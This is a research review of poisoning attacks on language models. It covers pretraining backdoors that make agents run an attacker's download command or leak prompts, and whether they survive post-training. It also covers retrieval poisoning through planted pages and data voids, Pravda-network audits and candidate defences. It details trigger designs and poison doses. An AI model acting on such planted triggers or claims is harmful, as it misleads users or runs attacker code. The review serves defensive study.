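Post-training changes a model's behaviour much more than a little extra web text does. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained coding models that already had a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean examples of coding work cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or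 discourages what a model does in its own attempts at a task. If the trigger never appears, the model never shows the planted behaviour, so the training cannot discourage it. These models had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, though, and the rates may differ for backdoors planted in pretraining.

Post-training can also shift opinions that rarely appear in its data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes a search for brand recommendations in 26 product categories across 260,000 pairs of answers from OLMo 3's preference training. In only three pairs, the better answer named the brand that the model came to favour. The same training changed unrelated tastes. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter model picked pesto 5% of the time before post-training and 67% afterwards.

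Facts may be more stable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training had little influence on where Llama 3.1 models store factual knowledge. Later training might therefore leave a planted fact in place, but it could also change the answer stored there.

### Four attacks on pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiments to follow poison from pretraining through post-training. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. The poison imitated chats between a user and an assistant, in formats that other developers' models use. They then fine-tuned the models on clean, helpful and safe conversations and applied preference training. They tested four attack goals in separate models.

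| Goal | Planted behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, including any private text, after a trigger | Survived, and leaked more than a handwritten attack did in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Jailbreaking | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
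| Belief manipulation | Favouring one product, or the wrong side of a factual comparison, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |

Post-training counters jailbreaking more directly than the other attack goals. Safety data contains many harmful requests with safe answers, and these clean examples competed with the planted behaviour even though none included the trigger. By contrast, nothing in the data showed the model what to do after the gibberish trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason the jailbreak did not survive: their models had too little training to answer a harmful request coherently. The trigger often made these models produce muddled text, so the poison still had some effect. In earlier "sleeper agent" experiments, backdoors that researchers had added by fine-tuning survived safety training.

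The denial-of-service attack also survived at much lower doses, and clearly worked when 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poison. Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor with less than half as much, 420,000 tokens in 250 documents. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive.

Belief manipulation is the closest of the four to fact corruption. The researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. If they divided the poison evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens. Each comparison had only 40 different training conversations, so each conversation must have appeared hundreds of times. The results show that heavy repetition can leave a lasting bias about famous subjects, but not whether obscure ones would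 need less. The test also compared only the probabilities of two prepared answers, and a model can assign the false one a higher probability without giving it when asked.

### Backdoors in command-line agents

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used three stages of post-training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing terminal commands. The stages were fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples plus some safety data, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

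One trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker putting it there. The poison included statements of the rule linking the trigger to the command, and sample conversations that demonstrated it.

The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command. The table shows the results with 0.1% poison after all three stages, averaged over three training runs.

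| Parameters | Ordinary string, stated rule | Ordinary string, demonstration | Rare string, stated rule | Rare string, demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes a large difference. On a single attempt, the largest model with the stated rule produced the command 50.9% of the time for the ordinary string and 1.8% of the time for the rare one. But an attacker may need only one success, and an agent can encounter the same trigger many times.

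The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and the poisoned models averaged within a point of unpoisoned models on general benchmarks.

The backdoor's success rate was usually low straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format. With the stated rule and the ordinary string, it rose to 92.0% in the largest model after fine-tuning and then barely changed. This stability agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning leaves a surviving backdoor mostly intact. But without a meaningful success rate from before fine-tuning, the experiment can't show how much of the backdoor that training erased.

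The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the data, which is about 500,000 documents at the average length implied by the smaller runs. If each document had the inclusion probability estimated for comments on other people's pages, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 385 million pages.

The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string and the largest model. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts but only 0.07% of individual attempts, so only a little of the backdoor survived. With 50,000 documents, it produced the command on 0.8% of prompts. More poison presumably doesn't weaken a backdoor, so the difference is probably noise from single training runs.

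### Why stating the rule works better

Demonstrations teach a model how an assistant responds in a conversation. Post-training teaches the same thing, so its examples of good responses can replace the planted ones. A stated rule looks more like a fact about the world. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting the rule, and the agent may then act on it. An attacker also does not know which chat format a developer will use, but a rule that the model has read in many kinds of ordinary writing should depend less on the format.

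Experiments on false facts support this explanation. In *Believe It or Not*, documents implanted a false fact more effectively when they agreed with one another and restated it directly, while realism mattered much less. Documents that state a rule can likewise agree with one another and restate the rule directly. But the stated-rule documents came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so greater variety may account for some of the gap between the two kinds of poison.

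The effects of planted descriptions do not always survive later training, either. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems. They then tested the models on choices between acceptable and harmful actions in imagined situations. Before post-training, a model trained without the added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and 51% for one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

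The effect of training on documents about good behaviour persisted through post-training, but the effect of documents about bad behaviour did not. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, although other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm. The effects of training documents may therefore last longer when post-training reinforces them or doesn't address their subject. For example, post-training data is unlikely to cover how to handle one company's file paths, though it has plenty of examples of how an assistant should behave.

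### Does size help planted behaviour survive?

The agents' backdoors were stronger in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that planted brand preferences faded more in larger models after instruction tuning. Results from other studies are mixed.

| Planted behaviour | Parameters | Strength after later training as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Brand preference (Graf and colleagues) | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Mostly fell |
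| Running an attacker's program (Hu and colleagues) | 0.6 to 4 billion | Rose |
| Repeating private text (Zhang and colleagues) | 604 million to 7 billion | Rose |
| Gibberish and false comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | 604 million to 7 billion | No clear pattern |
| Harmful command by a coding agent (Zhan and colleagues) | 3 to 30 billion | No clear pattern |

The two conflicting studies measured different things. The brand study compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, which even a very small model can provide. In the agent study, models had to write a working command with the right web address. A small model might learn to respond to the trigger but get the command wrong, so part of the rise with model size could reflect larger models' greater ability to write commands.

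The type of planted behaviour may also affect whether it survives later training. Post-training can change a model's brand preferences even when the data hardly mentions brands. If larger models generalise more broadly from post-training, they might lose a planted opinion more easily but still keep a planted response to a trigger. No one seems to have tested this by planting both in the same models.

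The evidence that larger agents are more vulnerable is also stronger for the ordinary string than for the rare one. All three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ended with higher success than any run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model when the string was ordinary, but the runs overlapped when it was rare. In a separate test with 50,000 poisoned documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% success, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion reached 0.8%. The smaller model had a poison fraction two and a half times as high, which may have raised its success rate. But 20.8% was more than twice the best result for that size in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance differences between training runs can apparently be as large as the effect of size.

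### Why the ordinary string beat the rare one

Concept sparsity seems to predict the opposite result, because a string that never occurs in ordinary text has no clean documents to compete with.

However, the researchers tested the two triggers in different kinds of request. They put the rare string into tasks unrelated to the planted command, such as finding recently changed files, and excluded any request to download or install something. They put the ordinary string into requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is reasonable, so the planted command was close to what the user wanted.

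The position of the rare string made little difference. In the main test it appeared in a block of extra text after the task, such as a chat message or part of a log. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the task instead, success in the largest model was 12.5%, compared with 10.5% in the main test. The kind of task is a more likely explanation. Setup requests alone did not cause the behaviour, since unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command, but they may have made a poisoned model more likely to produce it. To test this, researchers would have to put the rare string into setup requests and the file paths into unrelated tasks.

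The ordinary string may also have been easier to learn. It worked as well with new paths as with those in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern. Unlike a string of odd characters, a path containing a company's name already has meaning for a language model, which could help the model connect the path with instructions about that company's computers.

An "ordinary" trigger can still be rare. Web text may contain very few paths with that company's name, and even fewer explanations of what an agent should do with them. The study doesn't report how many clean documents contain each trigger. Even if those counts differed greatly, 500,000 poisoned documents would probably outnumber the clean ones in both cases, so the experiment can't show whether the sparser target needs less poison.

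Runs with less poison are better suited to the question, but there are too few of them to answer it. The ordinary string never worked in finished agents trained with 250 or 2,500 poisoned documents. The rare string did work with 2,500 in the largest model, but the researchers did not test the ordinary string under those conditions. The results so far therefore neither contradict nor confirm the idea that sparser targets need less poison.

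### What remains untested

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues left this stage out. It might weaken planted behaviour, much as clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It could also strengthen poison that passes the quality filters, because the model would train on it late. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 10% of training before post-training produced most of the benefit.

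No published experiment seems to have followed poison from pretraining through full post-training in a model anywhere near the size of the largest commercial ones. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to study somewhat larger models. The team planted harmless triggers and fictional facts while pretraining open models with up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They also released fine-tuned versions of some of the models, so other researchers can check which of these survive fine-tuning.

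The largest gap in the evidence concerns corrupted facts about rare subjects. Tian and Rizoiu combined false statements about capital cities with some instruction tuning, but they did so to measure broad knowledge, and capitals are well known. In another of their experiments, later training on true statements corrected direct answers about the capital but not the decisions that depended on it. They also trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australian bushfires. It still claimed in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson. After training on corrected versions of the posts, a model made the claim in 3 of 36. The 15 answers often left out the false number from the posts, so a test for the planted detail alone could miss the parts of the story that remain.

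Researchers could extend the fictional-birthplace experiment by taking the same models through the usual post-training stages and testing them after each one. Post-training data would almost never mention these people, so the false birthplaces might survive. But post-training can teach a model to hedge or refuse when a question is obscure. The model might then stop giving the false birthplace while still storing it, so the test would need to compare the probabilities of the true and false answers as well as check what the model writes.

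## Flooding the web on thinly covered topics to steer chatbot answers

Planted text can also reach a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot was never trained on it. Many chatbots search the web when they get a question and write their answer from the pages they find, a process called retrieval. If a search turns up little else on the subject, a single planted page can be enough to steer the answer.

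### Training and live search

Text meant for training has to be collected by crawlers and survive filtering and post-training, and it can't affect anyone until a developer releases a model trained on it. After that, blocking the original page does not remove what the model has learned, so developers can only filter such text out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, excluded from its training data web domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network.

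A page meant for live search can affect a chatbot's answers within a day of publication. The effect ends when the search engine drops the page or the chatbot's developer blocks the site, unless the same text is available elsewhere. Some pages can also influence a chatbot through its training data. Chatbots can find the Pravda network's pages through search, and Common Crawl holds tens of thousands of them that a developer might train on.

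It is often hard to tell how a false claim got into a chatbot's answer. A link in the answer shows that the chatbot found the linked page through search. Without a link, the claim could have come from search or training data, or the model could have made it up.

### What a data void is

Researchers described this weakness in search engines before chatbots were widely used. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies its title term to search queries for which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people, for which a search returned mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the town and did some basic search optimisation could probably have reached the first page of results. On Bing, fewer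 than 3% of queries led to a click beyond the first page.

Some voids last only a few hours. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit quickly linked the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, while little reliable information was available. The false claim reached the first page of search results, and a Newsweek headline about it spread it further.

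A data void is the counterpart of concept sparsity in search, but it depends on the wording of the query as well as the subject, so a well-covered subject can contain many voids. Many reliable sources discuss crime in the United States, but Golebiewski and boyd found that almost nobody outside white supremacist groups made websites using the phrase "black on white crime". People who searched for it therefore found mostly those groups' material.

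### How an obscure question leads to a planted answer

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with an imaginary children's supplement called Ulvexa. The seller invents the name, publishes a few pages about the product, and praises it in a parenting forum. A parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe. The chatbot searches for the name and finds only the seller's pages, because no others exist. It summarises them in a confident answer with several citations. A list of search results might have shown the parent that all the sources were obscure, but a fluent summary can hide this.

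A simple formula shows why the number of honest pages matters so much. Suppose the model reads the top s search results, the attacker has published m pages, and h honest pages rank above all of them. The number of planted pages the model reads is

min(m, max(0, s − h)).

The table covers a hypothetical case in which the model reads five results and the attacker has three pages. The last column shows the result if the attacker's pages rank first instead.

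| Honest pages matching the query | Planted pages read if honest pages rank first | Planted pages read if planted pages rank first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In this example, a page that ranks sixth has no effect, whereas in training even an outnumbered document has a small one. Honest coverage can therefore protect a subject completely, but only if the search engine ranks it above the planted pages.

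The model might also reject a planted claim because it contradicts what the model learned in training. But when Gottesman and colleagues put false statements in prompts, they found that this protection was weakest for the same obscure subjects.

### Five planted passages among millions

The best-known laboratory attack on retrieval makes the planted text rank first. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. In these systems, a program called a retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors, then gives the language model the five passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The three collections each contained 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia or the web.

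The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The planted passage has two parts,

P = S ⊕ I,

where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. I is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, which claims that Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. S gets the passage retrieved. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is simply the question itself, since no text is more similar to a question than its own wording.

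Before the attack, a system using Google's PaLM 2 correctly answered 70% to 83% of the 100 questions from each collection. With five planted passages per question, it gave the false answer to between 91% and 99% of them. With GPT-4, the range was 92% to 97%. Both models are now old.

The planted passages usually displaced almost all others, making up 96% of those retrieved from the smallest collection. In effect, the attack created a data void even though honest passages existed. Without the copied question at the front, the planted passages' share fell to 48%, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 69%. This suggests that honest passages offer some protection when they reach the model. But these shares are averages, and the planted passages may have filled all five places for some questions and none for others.

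Later attacks need only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a passage that mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and says that the latest data confirms the false one. This could lead the model to dismiss accurate passages as outdated. In a second version, a language model writes the false claim as more natural text, so that it also affects related questions the attacker did not anticipate. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents another single-document attack.

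The attack in *PoisonedRAG* is harder to carry out on the open web because search engines consider things like a site's reputation, while the paper's retriever ranked passages only by their similarity to the question. The attacker also had to know roughly how the question would be worded.

### One page on the open web

Guerra and colleagues tested commercial chatbots under more realistic conditions. They invented 56 harmless false stories about business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one web page about each. Some stories used made-up terms, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones". Others revived old terms with new meanings, renamed familiar ideas, affirmed odd conspiracy theories, or attached a false detail to a recent event. One page explained why all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red.

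After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each story in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. The planted page influenced the answer or appeared among its sources 31% of the time. That rate depended heavily on where the page was.

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
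| A site more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new site submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| A new site left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A search engine therefore has to find the attacker's page. But the sites in the middle row were new GitHub Pages sites with no other pages or incoming links, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need an established site. Adding statistics, citations and other features that are supposed to attract chatbots made no detectable difference.

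The 31% includes answers that expressed doubt about the page and a few that only listed it as a source. In 109 of the 504 answers (about 22%), the chatbot used the planted content with no nearby warning. Sceptical questions produced more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer. In response to these questions, ChatGPT flagged the content in 54% of the answers that used it and Gemini in 29%.

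Stories attached to recent events worked best and conspiracy questions worst. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that loaded questions may make chatbots more cautious, but they tested neither explanation.

All the questions contained the invented claim or term, as if the user had already heard it. The study therefore can't show how often people would come across such pages by asking general questions. It also did not compare data voids with well-covered topics. A page with a story involving the heavily reported Epstein case influenced only one of nine answers, but a page about a much less prominent energy meeting was no more influential, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of coverage.

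### Hot dogs, an invented disease and product recommendations

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran a less formal test in 2026. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a fictitious South Dakota contest. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search results and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he told Scientific American's podcast in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also wrote a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the podcast's host searched for these officers, Google's AI summary named two that Germain had invented.

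A rival reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published an article ranking herself first, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other sites, including the BBC, had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If so, the topic was no longer thinly covered, and her single article competed with several pages about him.

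In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, tested a more serious subject with her team by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. They published two blog posts and two fake research papers about it, one of which said that it was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real by April. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not name the condition, so a planted page can sometimes reach people who have never heard the invented term. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to trace how text passes through training data, but answers that appeared within a few months seem more likely to have come from live search.

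Companies use similar methods to sell products. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found AI answers that drew on a fake study a company had posted about a medical product it sold, and others that drew on promotional material about personal finance. The scammers behind the fake pump.fun documentation also exploited thin coverage of a topic.

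Even popular product categories can include thinly covered questions. Many people write about accounting software, but a question such as "which is the best accounting software for a small charity?" may match few independent reviews. A company can fill many of these gaps by publishing a page for each question.

PPC Land reports that search specialists had noticed self-promoting lists in Google's AI answers by May 2025. A year later, Google stated explicitly that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Gizmodo explains that Google can rank sites that break the rules lower or remove them from the results. Google can do this because the planted text is on a web page rather than in a model's parameters.

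### The argument over the Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has been at the centre of a dispute about whether propagandists are deliberately manipulating chatbots, a tactic often called "LLM grooming". The dispute has been harder to settle because the term can mean influencing either training data or search results.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit that started the argument. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the network had spread.

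According to Gizmodo, the chatbots repeated the false story 33.55% of the time, debunked it 48.22% of the time and gave no real answer 18.22% of the time. These percentages match 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450. That total would fit a design with three versions of each question, like an earlier NewsGuard audit that used neutral, leading and malicious prompts.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. On a single day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and only four of these used the link to support a false claim.

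They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or the rules for classifying answers. They also say that it chose obscure prompts to get around safety filters, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Alena Radina describes trying two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false, but this was a very small test, done several months later.

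NewsGuard also sells AI developers data for blocking false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But Alyukov and colleagues describe their own study as preliminary, and its 416 answers to 13 questions provide much less independent evidence than answers to 416 different questions would.

Their main argument against grooming is that the Pravda links appeared only in answers to narrow questions. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and led to 14 of the links. The researchers based another five on details found only in Pravda stories, and these led to the remaining 20. The three questions about widely debunked claims led to none. Those three account for only 96 of the 416 answers, so they would have produced about eight links if the links had been spread evenly. Zero is noticeably lower, but this result depends on three questions, and nearly all the links came from one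 chatbot, Copilot.

By contrast, about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims came from Gemini. How often a chatbot links to Pravda is therefore not a reliable measure of how often it repeats Pravda's stories. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up.

### Why flooding and data voids are not rivals

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. They reason that successful grooming would produce links for many kinds of questions, not just narrow ones. That would follow if the network could outrank established news organisations. If it can't, its millions of articles will matter only where there are few honest pages, and flooding will produce the pattern they found.

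They also argue that the network does not seem to target voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the same story. This is evidence about the network's intentions, but the effect could be the same, since a publisher that covers almost everything will fill many voids without targeting them.

Sadeghi (2025), one of NewsGuard's two authors, had made the connection four months earlier in *AI and Data Voids*. It reports that chatbots generally did well on heavily covered events such as the massacre in Bucha, and worse where coverage was thin. For example, Russian media had claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen died in a missile strike on Ukraine in January 2025. The Danish military said it had no such F-16 instructor. Hardly any other pages connected that name with a pilot, so the false story both created a data void and filled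 it. Several chatbots repeated the claim. They probably found it through search, because the story was only a few months old.

The language of a question can have a similar effect. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where reliable material was scarcer.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers can block a deliberate campaign's sites if the campaign is the main problem, but other unreliable pages may replace them if the main problem is missing information. NewsGuard's May 2025 audit gives some support to this concern. Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same kinds of stories, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead. Alyukov and colleagues also point out that information gaps need reliable coverage.

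None of these studies distinguishes false claims the chatbots found through web search from those they learned in training. Researchers could do this by asking the same questions with search on and off. If the false claims disappeared with search off, the chatbots had probably got them from live pages. If the claims remained, training would be a more likely source, as long as models trained before the stories appeared did not make the same claims.

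### Later audits

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, covered better-known topics. It put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in each of five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

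The wording of the prompt affected how often such sources appeared. They were in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim. The war is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so a general lack of information can't explain these results. A loaded question may lead the chatbot to search for a narrower topic that reliable sources don't cover. The chatbot may also be doing what the user asked, so the 11% figure is the best guide to ordinary use.

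The language of the prompt made little difference, perhaps because there is plenty of news coverage in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. But ChatGPT cited the same article by the Russian broadcaster RT in response to Italian, Spanish and German prompts. The article had been copied to an Azerbaijani site, which a ban on RT's own domains would not have blocked.

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that in 2026 the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. Demos also warns that chatbots may treat false material on trustworthy-looking sites as reliable. In September, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned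 state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered a related investigation by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

The highest rate comes from a study that deliberately chose data voids, the Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

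| Audit | Answers | What the questions were about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Apparently 450 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 34% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Mostly narrow false claims, some well known | 5% supported the claim |
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 | Major topics in the Ukraine war | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources |
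| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims from one propaganda organisation | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated a false or contested claim |

These figures do not show a trend, because the audits used different chatbots, questions and definitions of failure. GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones, while ISD counted citations even when the answer rejected the source's claims. The high rate in GDI's study fits the idea that chatbots are most vulnerable where honest coverage is thin, but GDI did not test the same models on well-covered topics, so it could not measure the difference. None of the audits estimates how often ordinary users receive planted claims, which depends partly on how often they ask about these obscure subjects.

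## Defences that take account of how rare a subject is

Most filters for training data score one document at a time. A page that gives 1990 as Nvidia's founding year can be fluent, on topic and otherwise accurate, so finding the error requires comparing the page with others about Nvidia. For an obscure company, there may be only three other pages to compare, and an attacker can easily publish more than that.

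### What ordinary filters find

Filters do catch crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on fine-tuning data containing a backdoor triggered by the word "BadMagick". One looked for words that were much more common than in a reference dataset. The other used a language model to identify suspicious themes and remove matching examples. Both removed every poisoned example, but the language-model filter also removed 6% of the clean ones.

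Poison that contains no strange word is harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of a dataset. In the fine-tuning data they examined, 2% of the examples were poison about chosen topics. Each detector examined the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together, each time flagging the most unusual 2%. Most of these nine set-ups found none of the poison. People could in principle do better, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls having experts screen whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

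A developer could instead use the number of documents about a subject to decide how closely to check new text about it. No published defence for language models appears to do this. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, list six measures for describing an attack, including its success rate and how much data it poisons, but none for how common the target is in clean data. Some existing tools count how often a word occurs or how often a search returns a page, but neither number is a count of the clean documents about a subject. Monitoring subjects for sudden growth, removing near-copies within a subject and requiring independent sources are therefore still proposals, and none has been tested against fact corruption in pretraining.

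### Watching for sudden growth

A spike detector would compare each new crawl with earlier ones. The developer runs an entity linker over the text, counts the new documents about each entity, and compares the count x with the usual number λ. If documents arrived independently at a steady rate, chance variation would be about √λ, so a simple score is

z = (x − λ) / √λ.

If an entity has gained one document a month and suddenly gains 60, it scores 59. A subject that normally gains a million documents a month would score 0.06 for an extra 60. The detector is therefore most sensitive for rare subjects, which are also those a few documents might corrupt. An attack on a common fact should be visible too if it needs about as many false documents as there are honest ones, since it would roughly double the text about that fact.

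Kandpal and colleagues showed with entity linking that it is practical to count the documents about a subject. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because the number of new documents about a subject can jump without any attack. Sutherland Springs, for example, went from almost no coverage to worldwide coverage in a day. A change in which sites the crawler visits can also produce a spike.

An attacker could avoid the alarm by publishing one false document a month. Over a year, an entity that usually gains 12 documents would gain 24. Even if the average publishing rate stayed constant, nearly 1,500 in every million such entities would gain at least 24 documents in a year by chance. But at this pace the attacker would need five years to publish 60 documents.

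Trigger phrases that an attacker invents are harder to monitor than entities because the developer does not know which phrases to count. A jump from zero to 250 documents would not by itself distinguish a trigger from the name of a new product, song or internet joke, which also starts from zero.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) proposes a similar alarm for retrieval systems, which would flag a document that users' questions suddenly start to retrieve after a long quiet period. It does not test the idea, because that would require watching a working system over time. It does test another count, the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions:

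QPD = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals).

A score near 1 suggests that a page was written to answer one kind of sensitive question. The score was the most consistent signal across the study's document collections. But a legitimate page about a rare disease might also score near 1, since few people would retrieve it for anything but questions about that disease.

### Copies and independent sources

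Ordinary deduplication looks for near-identical pages anywhere in the corpus. A version that takes account of rarity would also merge pages about the same obscure entity if they share most of their sentences or facts. Keeping the most recent copy, as OLMo 3's developers did, could preserve a poison pill and discard the original article.

Source corroboration compares claims across publishers. A program extracts statements such as "the company was founded in 1990", groups them by subject, and counts how many independent publishers make each one. The developer then removes or gives less weight to statements that too few publishers make.

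Deciding which publishers are independent is the difficult part. A simple count would treat the Pravda network's 88 websites as 88 sources. The fake pump.fun documentation would also have passed a rule that required three sources, because the scammers had spread it across four reputable sites with different owners. Scoring publishers by how often they agree with others might not help, because a publisher of poison pills is accurate about almost everything.

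### Sixty new documents in a month

Suppose 40 accurate documents about a small company appeared on 30 websites over 40 months, and then 60 more appear in one month. The new documents might be near-copies on two sites an attacker owns, or reworded comments an attacker posted on 60 different sites. They could also be articles on 45 sites about a real fire at the company's factory, many based on one news agency report.

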